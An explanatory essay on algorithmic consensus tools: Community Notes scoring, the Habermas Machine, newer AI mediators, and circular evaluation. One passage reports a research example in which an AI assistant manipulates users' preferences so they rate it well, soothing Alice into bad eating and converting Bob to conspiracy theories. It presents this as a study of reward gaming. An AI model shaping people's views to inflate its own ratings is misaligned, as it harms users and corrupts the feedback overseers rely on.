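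The model with one line loses the information that people at one end of the trust line found these notes helpful. Whether X should use that information depends on what the system is meant to do. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more permissive.

Goyal and colleagues argue for keeping one dimension. A single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and a typical Community Notes rater has rated fewer than 1% of notes, so extra dimensions could fit noise and make the note intercepts less reliable. This concern is reasonable for a third dimension, but the tests on hidden ratings largely resolve it for the second, at least when the goal is to describe how people rate.

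Notes can also go unpublished because too few people are available to rate them. X has published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Greek notes receive about half as many ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate.

### The busiest raters

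A small share of raters supplies most of the ratings used for both the line and the verdicts. Nudo and colleagues examined about 184 million ratings that 1.3 million people had submitted up to December 2025, and found that 20% of the raters had submitted roughly 80% of them. Andreou and Sirivianos excluded anyone with fewer than ten ratings and still found that the most active 1% of raters had submitted 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% had submitted 61.5%.

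Busy raters have more influence because they rate more notes and do more than others to determine the axis of disagreement, although the model gives them no extra weight on any one note. The penalties also pull their factors towards zero less than those of occasional raters. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, only raters with at least 50 ratings form two distinct political camps.

The busiest raters are also more partisan, according to Nudo and colleagues. They studied ratings of notes on posts by authors whom earlier research had labelled Democratic or Republican. They counted approval of a note that called a Republican's post misleading as a sign of leaning against Republicans, and so on. The most active tenth of raters split into camps that were further apart than those of other raters, and leaned Republican overall. This measure cannot distinguish bias from good judgement, because a fair-minded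 rater would also approve many notes against one party if that party's posts were more often misleading. And partisan raters are not necessarily a problem for a rule that requires agreement between people from both sides.

Nudo and colleagues tested how much the verdicts depend on the most active raters by deleting their ratings and running X's code again. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes, or about 3%, lost that status. When they deleted the top 10,000, who make up less than 1% of all raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%.

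Ten people out of 1.3 million clearly affect a surprising number of notes. Part of the effect may come from having fewer ratings, since a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would have shown how large that part is, but Nudo and colleagues do not report such a test. They also switched off the rule that fixes verdicts after two weeks, so the results measure how sensitive the scoring is, but X's published notes would have changed less.

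Goyal and colleagues propose giving raters unequal weight instead. Their version of the model adds a number for each rater, which is higher if their ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, follow the estimated quality of notes more closely. On popular notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. There is no agreed measure of a note's true quality, so accuracy here means how close an early estimate comes to the one based on many more ratings. A rater who was right about a note when most others were wrong would tend to lose influence under this scheme.

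## The Habermas Machine: predicted endorsement by each participant

Unlike Polis and Community Notes, which can score a statement only after people have voted on it, the Habermas Machine scores its drafts before anyone has read them. It does this by predicting how each member of the group would rank them. The group then votes on the few drafts that score best. The endorsement reported in the experiments comes from these votes, not from the predictions.

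### From private opinions to a group statement

A session usually brings together five people for about an hour to discuss three questions. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words on the first question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long and gives reasons as well as a position. Participants don't see each other's opinions. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each side privately and then makes a proposal.

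The machine writes several group statements from these opinions. Participants rate how strongly they endorse each statement, rate its quality regardless of whether they agree, and rank all the statements by how much they agree with them. The statement that wins on the participants' own rankings goes back to the group, and each person writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the group rates and ranks in the same way. Finally, each participant chooses between the first winner and the winning revised statement. Participants know throughout that an algorithm writes the statements.

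An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, follows one group that discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first round mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government raise turnout by other means, which none of the participants had suggested. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who don't vote. A group statement can therefore contain ideas that nobody in the group put forward, though a good human mediator might have proposed the same thing.

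### Training on earlier participants

Each statement the machine returns began as one of 16 drafts. The model that writes them is a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The personalised reward model is a smaller version with 1.4 billion. The system repeats the process to give a group several statements to choose from.

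Tessler and colleagues trained both models on data from 2,473 people, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. The writing model learned to imitate group statements that these participants had rated highly for quality. According to the LessWrong explainer, a statement needed an average rating above 5 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers repeated the training three times with new participants.

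The reward model learned from rankings. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and gives the draft a score, $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that this person would rank draft $a$ above draft $b$:

$$P(a \text{ above } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until these chances fit earlier participants' choices. The researchers also trained it to predict whether people would rate a draft's quality highly, so its scores may partly reflect good writing.

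"Personalised" means only that the model has read what this person wrote. If someone writes two vague lines, the model has very little information about their views. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, warn that the model may also predict less accurately for people who write non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They compare this to a confusing ballot paper, which makes it harder for some people to vote as they intend.

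The small reward model predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that was given instructions but no special training for the task. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the result doesn't show whether the specialised model would outperform a current general-purpose one.

### Counting the predicted votes

For each participant, the system ranks the drafts by the reward model's scores, ignoring how far apart the scores are. It then picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft in these comparisons wins.

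Suppose five residents of the town with the disputed high street use the machine. Drafts A1, A2 and A3 all propose closing the street to cars permanently, in slightly different words. Draft B proposes a trial of Sunday closures.

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
| Ben | A2 | A1 | A3 | B |
| Cho | A3 | A1 | A2 | B |
| Dev | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |
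| Eve | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |

If only first choices counted, B would win with two votes, because the three supporters of closure split theirs. Under the Schulze method, A1 wins because it beats B by 3 to 2 and each of its near-copies by 4 to 1. This protection against split votes matters when one program writes all the drafts, since many are likely to be similar.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Among seven people, draft A might beat B by 5 to 2, B might beat C by 5 to 2, and C might beat A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins is as strong as its narrowest win. A beats C through B with a strength of 5, while C beats A directly with a strength of 4, so A wins.

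The example of the five residents also shows that this is a form of majority rule. Dev and Eve both prefer B to any permanent closure, and A1 wins anyway. Their rankings do not record whether they could live with A1. Strong opposition from one side would usually disqualify a statement in Polis or Community Notes, but here any protection for Dev and Eve has to come from the drafts. If all 16 drafts are written to accommodate all five opinions, the majority can only choose among compromises. The designers made sure that no two drafts were identical, but took no other special steps to make them diverse or representative. They argue in their 2026 paper that future systems could use a different voting rule to give minorities more weight.

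An earlier system suggests that changing the rule may not change much. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described the machine's precursor, which had a similar writing model and reward model but no critiques and no simulated election. It combined the predicted agreement scores directly, using a formula from welfare economics:

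$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is how much person $i$ is likely to agree with a statement, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to those who like it least. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it gives the geometric mean, which ranks statements in the same order as the product of the scores. As $\alpha$ grows very large, it approaches the lowest score in the group.

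Suppose four people would rate one statement 7 and a fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate another statement 5. The first statement has the higher average, 5.8 to 5. The second has the higher geometric mean, 5 to 4.7, and the higher minimum, 5 to 1.

When Bakker and colleagues tried these versions on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They think this is because statements chosen for a high average already took minority views into account. Another possible reason is that in about half of the discussions everyone started on the same side.

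The 2022 study tested whether the statements reflected the group's opinions. The researchers left some participants' opinions out when generating a statement, without telling them. These participants agreed with the result about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than those whose opinions were included, but rated its quality about the same. The model was evidently using what people wrote, not just producing generally agreeable statements. Participants also preferred the best machine statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, but those opinions were fairly easy to beat because they weren't written to speak for the group.

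By 2024 the team had replaced the welfare formula with an election based on rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't record how strongly Dev and Eve object.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and bonuses that could raise their base pay by about half if the group preferred what they wrote. Neither the mediators nor the machine had a critique round. In this comparison, group members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time.

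The figure measures what the designers trained the system to raise, and the lead is modest. The machine also had 16 drafts and a forecast of the vote, while the mediator had several minutes to write one statement. The comparison is fair for someone deciding which to use, but it doesn't show that the machine understood the disagreement better.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after a statistical adjustment for length.

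The 155 outside raters give a more independent view of the texts. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They found no difference in how polarising the statements were.

The writing model learned from texts that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, which is close to training it for clarity and informativeness. Nobody trained either model specifically to summarise fairly or to include the minority, and on these points the machine did no better than briefly trained amateurs. According to the summary published with the paper, however, outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". This may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, which is a narrower kind of fairness.

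### What the critiques added

Another 1,692 people went through the full procedure with critiques. In the three cohorts, they preferred the revised winner to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. This, too, is the kind of preference that the training was meant to satisfy.

People might favour a revised statement just because they saw it last, or because they had put work into it. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after adjusting for length.

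So the content of the critiques mattered, not just the effort of writing them. But the rankings cannot show whether a revision resolved an objection or only mentioned it, and a mention may be enough to please the person who raised it.

The researchers also removed parts of the machine to see which ones mattered. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. Predicting people's votes was, in other words, the best way to win them. (Whether that makes the evaluation circular depends on what the votes are supposed to prove.)

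### Whether people changed their minds

Participants rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of participants on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. One person changing sides usually moves agreement in a group of five by 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

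This measure differs from the one used in training, because the designers didn't train the machine to change anyone's position. The two are still related, since the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more the other members' initial views influenced their final positions. Greater agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, because a group can converge on a mistake.

Seeing other people's opinions was probably not enough on its own to bring participants closer together. The researchers tested this by having 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a group statement, and their group agreement did not rise.

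But this comparison removed both the critique round and the group statements, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. It also does not show that the mediator had to be an AI. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, and they suggest that private mediation itself may be responsible.

The surveys at the end of each round make it hard to tell how much participants were influenced. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group opinion was the best expression of their current view, compared with 33.3% for the opinion they had written themselves.

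If both questions cover the same rounds, in at least a quarter of them people reported no change of mind but still preferred the machine's words to their own. One explanation is that the machine's statement expressed their view better than they could in five minutes. The group statements were about twice as long as the average opinion and drew on other people's reasons. Another explanation is that people had adopted a slightly different view without noticing. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Asking participants to write their opinion again a week later, without the statement in front of them, would have helped distinguish between the two.

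### Minority weight and majority drift

To find out whose views went into the statements, the researchers used a language model that converts text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for a sentence agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing, then placed every opinion and group statement along it. Participants' places on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they had reported, which is good but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

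Tessler and colleagues then calculated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers think the first statement tends to suit the majority, and the minority's objections then bring the revision closer to the minority's view.

This measure is useful evidence because it is unrelated to the training goal, but it doesn't show that a statement includes the minority's arguments. A statement that took no clear position would land near the middle of the line and so appear to give the minority more than its share. The outside raters, who could read for content, found the machine no better than human mediators at including the minority view, though the statements they compared had not gone through critiques.

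The machine may be winning endorsement with vague statements. Its designers say in their 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland text. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, reanalysed the machine's statements on eight topics, about 70 per topic. They had a language model play people with different backgrounds and judge whether each statement would permit various specific actions. They rated a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated readers disagreed.

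More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, since vagueness made supporters less keen without winning over opponents. But the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers, and in the one test against real people, on 20 university speech policies, the simulated and human scores correlated at only 0.48. Every statement in the analysis also came from a system already trained to write statements people would endorse, so the result does not show how people would rate something as empty as "the council should listen to residents".

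The revised texts gave more weight to the minority, but the participants moved towards the majority. Among discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%. If people had changed sides at random, the minority would have grown more often, because the majority has more members to lose. Something therefore drew people towards the majority, whether the arguments, social pressure or the statements.

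Tessler and colleagues tested one version of the last explanation by counting how many of the statements each group saw were on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups that saw more of these statements did not move significantly further towards the majority. This makes it less likely that people moved just because they kept reading the majority's position. The test reveals little about influence that the line cannot measure, such as a statement that sits in the middle but gives the majority's reasons more persuasively.

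### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid tasks, but the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to represent the UK population. The researchers ran the procedure with these 200 in April and May 2023. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

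Endorsement, a measure of the training goal, was about as high in this better sample as in the earlier cohorts. Group agreement, which measures how positions changed, rose again. Because every group got the same questions, the researchers could also look for shifts in the same direction across groups.

They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support rose for encouraging national pride (42% to 57%), a higher minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net zero (75% to 80%). Views on Brexit did not move. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports on a public talk by two of the designers. Asked about attitude change on polarised topics such as Brexit, Tessler said that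 deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. He also accepted that the method is only "minimally deliberative".

Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A shift in the same direction across separate groups roughly fits that proposal, but it would also be expected if the same language model had nudged every group the same way. The researchers therefore checked whether groups that had seen more statements leaning towards "agree" moved further in that direction. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate.

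The test also relies on differences between groups, and there would be few to detect if the model had slanted an issue the same way for everyone. Properly testing whether the AI's biases caused the shifts would require a comparison assembly that discussed the same nine questions with human mediators or a different language model. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a stronger claim than their test can support.

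### Newer mediators

The 2024 paper describes a system built on a 2022 language model and tested in 2023, entirely on people in the UK. Later researchers have mostly changed the design rather than repeated the experiments, and Michiel Bakker, who co-led the original work, co-wrote several of the newer papers. An independent rerun of the comparison between the system and human mediators, preferably professional ones, would be more useful than another variant of the design.

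*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine holds a vote on finished drafts but has no fair procedure for writing them. It proposes taking the participants into account as the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). One version searches for the text that suits its least satisfied participant as well as possible. This would address the problem Dev and Eve faced, that a fair vote couldn't help them if the drafts had already left them out.

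For larger groups, the designers propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. People could check the result at every stage. But repeated majority rule can let a minority position win. If six people in ten are enough to carry a table, six tables to carry a cluster and six clusters to carry the whole, a position could win with the support of 216 people out of 1,000. Mixing views at each stage might prevent this, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

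Newer language models can also take part in a live conversation. In a Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people worked in groups of three to divide real money between charities. Each group had three five-minute text discussions. In the larger of the two experiments, one discussion had an AI facilitator that summarised it, another had an AI facilitator that followed a list of principles for avoiding common problems, and one had no facilitator. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on where the $7,200 went, which gave participants a reason to seek consensus.

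Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation in the transcripts was no more equal. In an exploratory analysis, Parisi and colleagues found that facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

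These results do not contradict the 2024 ones, because facilitating a five-minute chat is a different job from writing statements and collecting critiques as a mediator. But the results show that people can prefer a process that brings them no closer together, and that an AI can influence a decision without changing how much people agree. A figure like the 56% would not show either effect.

*Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users, takes prediction much further. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* on 140 deliberations in which 159 agents took part. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions without asking the user. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine, but no person needs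 to vote.

The agents' opinions were too similar to one another. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The similarity seems to come from the language model's own tendencies, and an election among such opinions could produce a consensus that the users do not share.

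Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, across ten deliberations. Two language models rated how well each statement represented the users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method was rated the most representative, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Telling a language model to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9.

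Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly actionable, but their two judges disagreed about this more than the conclusion suggests. The users did not rate the statements themselves. One judge found the specific statement more representative than a basic AI summary for only 26% of users. The other found it more representative for 87%, close to that judge's 93% for the site's own method.

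Habermolt users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invited them to review something their agent had done. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had revised one. When the Habermas Machine predicts a ranking wrongly, the group may miss a draft it would have liked, but its members still vote on the remaining drafts and can object to the winner. In Habermolt, a wrong prediction counts as the user's vote until the user notices it.

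## When an evaluation is circular and when it is not

An evaluation is circular when its standard already presupposes a favourable result, or when the process being evaluated produced that result. Some critics see this circularity in the Habermas Machine, which predicts how people will vote and whose main result is that people voted for its statements. Wichers's 2026 essay in Noema magazine, *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, lists the machine's successes (participants preferred its statements, groups converged, divisions narrowed) and objects that "those outcomes were also the measure of success".

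Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Designers choose a scoring rule, and with it an idea of what a good group statement is.
2. The rule influences what people or machines write and how people rate it.
3. The designers report success by the same rule or a close relative of it.

The conclusion is that reported success is weak evidence that the process was good.

The first premise is true of all three systems, but also of every school exam and clinical trial, since somebody always has to decide what to measure. Wichers objects that the people who decide are unelected and that the losing side cannot contest their decision through a democratic procedure. This objection concerns who decides, so it would apply even if the evaluation were flawless.

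The second premise claims an influence on both writing and rating. The influence on writing is certain for the Habermas Machine, because its writing model learned from statements that people had rated highly. For Polis it is a plausible guess. An influence on rating would weaken the evaluation more, because the raters supply the evidence. Community Notes raters have some reason to predict the verdict, since the software may exclude people whose ratings often differ from it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no such reason, so any influence on their standards would have to come from taking part.

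Whether the third premise holds depends on the figure. The 56% preference for the machine's statements over human ones is closely related to the training goal, while the convergence of opinions is related more distantly. Wichers writes that the designers built the system to move people towards agreement, but they trained it to write statements that people would endorse, and a group can endorse a statement without anyone changing position. Her claim that the designers treated convergence as good news is better supported.

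How much a favourable result proves depends on how likely it would have been if the process were bad:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bad})}$$

If the result was equally likely either way, the last fraction is 1 and the result should not change anyone's mind. The town council's announcement of 94% support comes close to this case, because its rule would have produced a high figure either way. The 56% is fairly strong evidence that the machine writes statements people prefer to those written by briefly trained amateurs. It is much weaker evidence that the participants deliberated well, because they might also have preferred a smooth text that avoided the hard part of the question.

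A figure that is circular as evidence for one claim can therefore be sound evidence for another. The last fraction can fall towards 1 because the designers reuse a measure, the rule and the test are based on the same ideal, or the process changes the people who judge it.

### Reusing a measure

A company that develops a pill to lower blood pressure tests it by measuring blood pressure. This isn't circular, because the patients in the trial are new and the pill might not have worked on them. The same is true of the Habermas Machine. It learned from earlier participants, and the people who compared it with human mediators were new and could have preferred the humans, as they did 44% of the time.

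Reusing votes becomes a problem when the same votes both select the winning statement and measure its support. Suppose 20 people vote on 100 statements by tossing coins. No statement has more real support than any other, yet there is an 88% chance that at least one will get 75% agreement or more. An organiser who published that statement as the group's view would be reporting a chance result. If 20 more people voted on the same statement by tossing coins, on average half would agree with it.

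Polis's figures are open to this objection, because the votes that put a statement at the top are also cited as evidence of its support. In a large conversation, luck explains very little of that support. If all 1,238 people in the Uber consultation had voted on all 98 statements by tossing a coin, the most popular statement would have received about 54% agreement, far below the 80% or more that many of the real proposals reached. Luck matters more in the first days of a conversation, or in an opinion group with 20 members. An organiser can correct for it by asking a new sample to vote on the leading statements.

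### Sharing an ideal

If the rule and the test rest on the same mistaken idea, bringing in new judges will not reveal the mistake. Similarly, a pill might lower blood pressure in every new patient but prevent no strokes, and more blood pressure readings would not reveal that failure.

*SoCRATES* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI mediators in simulated disputes. It runs each dispute with and without the mediator and compares the consensus scores at the end, $S^{med}$ and $S^{unmed}$. The mediator's overall contribution is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

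$$\text{consensus gain}=\frac{S^{med}-S^{unmed}}{1-S^{unmed}}$$

If a dispute would have ended at 0.6 and the mediator brings it to 0.8, the gain is 0.5. This is a real test, because a clumsy mediator can leave the parties further apart than they would have been alone. But a mediator who wears down the weaker party could score as well as one who solves the problem. Another of the benchmark's measures rewards mediators for stepping in promptly when consensus drops, so a mediator who lets a useful argument continue would score lower on it.

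*Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, starts from a different ideal. Its rubric rates a statement's quality "independently of popular support", so a vague statement such as "the wage should be fair" can be popular and still score badly. A language model gives marks out of 100 for clarity, coherence, use of evidence, specificity and acknowledgement of uncertainty. Of the town's three statements, C ("The council should listen to residents") would presumably score poorly, and B, with its six-month limit and published results, much better.

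A council that scored its statements both ways would learn that popularity and specificity diverge, but not which to prefer. The rubric and consensus gain both reflect their designers' idea of a good statement, so more ratings on either scale would not settle the choice between them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an objection of this kind by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself treated consensus as a precondition of the right sort of discourse, not as a goal to steer it towards. If Volpe is right, raising endorsement from 56% to 90% would not answer the objection.

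A shared ideal may be correct, but its supporters have to defend it with an argument or with a result that the measure doesn't already contain. For example, a council could check whether agreements that scored well at the start were less likely to have collapsed two years later.

### If a fair procedure is enough

Defenders of these systems can reply that there is no standard separate from the procedure. They can say that any statement a group reaches through a fair procedure is the right one for that group, just as whoever is drawn in a fair lottery is the rightful winner.

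*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) distinguishes three relations between a procedure and a fair result. In perfect procedural justice, which Rawls thinks is rare in practice, there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to meet it. For example, if a cake should be shared equally, the person who cuts it can be required to take the last piece, so he will cut equal slices. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, but the procedure can fail to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if he did it, but even a properly conducted trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and any result of a fair procedure is fair. After a series of fair bets, for example, any distribution of the money is fair, because nothing except the bets determines who should have what.

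*The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), explains that a procedure can be justified by its results or can itself justify them. We judge a trial system by whether it reaches the right verdicts, but we accept the result of a lottery because the draw was fair. The reply to the circularity argument therefore works only if a group statement, like a lottery result, is justified by the procedure that produced it.

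A fair vote mostly doesn't settle whether a Community Note is right. If a vaccine trial had 30,000 participants, a note that says 300 is wrong even if people on every side find it helpful. Keith Coleman argues that an accurate note may inform nobody if one side distrusts it, but that is also an argument about consequences, which can be bad even when the vote was fair. X's extra hurdle for notes that many raters mark "Incorrect" would also make little sense if broad approval were all that mattered. Defenders of Community Notes therefore need to appeal to imperfect procedural justice, in which the right outcome is defined independently of the procedure, and to offer some evidence that the procedure tends to reach it.

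Judging Polis by its own definition of consensus is easier to defend when an organiser uses it to set an agenda. A town that has time to discuss five proposals needs a fair way to choose them, and there may be no correct list of five. But if the organiser presents the result as what the public thinks, the result can be wrong, because the public's opinions existed before the vote. If a ministry turns the proposals into law, people can ask whether the law works.

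The Habermas Machine is the hardest of the three to classify, because its designers defend it partly as fair and partly as effective. For Rawls, a pure procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Otherwise almost any distribution of money would be fair, since a fair game could have produced it. The machine's main election is a simulation that uses predictions of how participants would rank the drafts instead of their votes. Participants vote afterwards, but only on drafts that survived the simulation.

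The simulation therefore has to be defended as a trial is, by showing that it tends to reach the correct answer. Here the correct answer is how participants would have voted, and the simulation can get that wrong. Tessler and colleagues seem to accept this in their 2026 paper. They want the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone, and suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would bring participants closer to casting the votes themselves.

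A procedure must be fair from the start, even when people carry it out in full. In Rawls's gambling example, people bet voluntarily and nobody cheats. In Taiwan, some taxi associations did not take part in the Uber consultation, which may have made it unfair in a way that no vote within it could correct. Wichers points out that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not choose the questions. The researchers generated them with a language model and screened them for the risk of provoking offensive comments.

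Several procedures may also be fair, and Tessler and colleagues leave aside which principles of fairness are essential. Under the Schulze method, Ana, Ben and Cho get the permanent closure they want. Under a rule that gives Dev and Eve enough extra weight, the Sunday trial wins. A group could follow either rule honestly, and each result would then be as fair as a lottery draw, but that wouldn't settle which rule the group should use.

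The reply also implies that the 56% is irrelevant to whether the statement is right, which its supporters may not want to accept. If the procedure alone makes the statement right, endorsement can't make it more right, just as a lottery is no fairer when the winner is pleased. Designers who still cite endorsement as a sign of success are relying on a standard outside the procedure, and they have to defend that standard.

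### When the process changes its judges

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. "Final Alice" approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified "initial Alice".

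In another of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps and Bob rates each step at the time, the total is +800, because the first step converts him and he likes the other nine. If the original Bob rates all ten, the total is −1,000. A system that maximises the ratings people give at each step will therefore convert Bob, and his later ratings will count as evidence that it did well.

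Deliberation is supposed to change people, so a change alone does not make an evaluation circular. A resident who arrives in favour of closing the high street and leaves against it may have heard a good argument. Circularity is a more serious concern if taking part also changes what people count as a good discussion. Someone might arrive thinking that a discussion should expose weak arguments, and leave thinking that it should make everyone comfortable. If asked whether the session went well, they would judge it by a standard they acquired there.

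Experiments on mock trials show that a procedure can affect how people judge its result. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes one in which researchers led 111 male students to believe they were accused of something they knew they hadn't done. Some had an adversary trial, in which each side argues its case, and others had a non-adversary one. The researchers then told them they had been found innocent or guilty. Students who had the adversary trial considered the verdict fairer and more accurate, although all the students knew they were innocent. If a procedure can affect people's sense of accuracy even when they know the truth, it can probably also affect their sense of whether a statement represents the group.

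An AI mediator might have a similar effect. Wichers cites the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who warned that people who see a machine's statements as inherently neutral may examine them less critically. Tessler and colleagues report that, in surveys, Habermas Machine participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure, and often said they liked the process. These answers are decent evidence against open coercion, but people whose standards had shifted without their noticing would give the same ones.

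Some evidence also suggests that people come to like a method more as they use it. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, had groups of middle managers make strategic decisions by consensus, dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy. In dialectical inquiry, members debate a plan and a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a plan without having to propose another. Managers reacted better to each method as they gained experience with it. Their decisions also improved, so they may have liked their method more because they had become good at it.

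### Learning or conditioning

A change of standards is learning if it depends on something the person has found out, and conditioning if it comes from repetition, reward or a lack of alternatives. Suppose a resident used to think a majority vote settles a matter, then watched the losing side undermine a new bus lane for years, and now thinks the losers have to be able to live with the result. She can explain her reason to people who weren't there. If she learned that a contractor's mistakes had ruined the bus lane, she would have grounds to reconsider. Another resident, who came to value consensus because facilitators praised him whenever he gave way, has no such reason to offer, and no new facts about the bus lane would change his mind.

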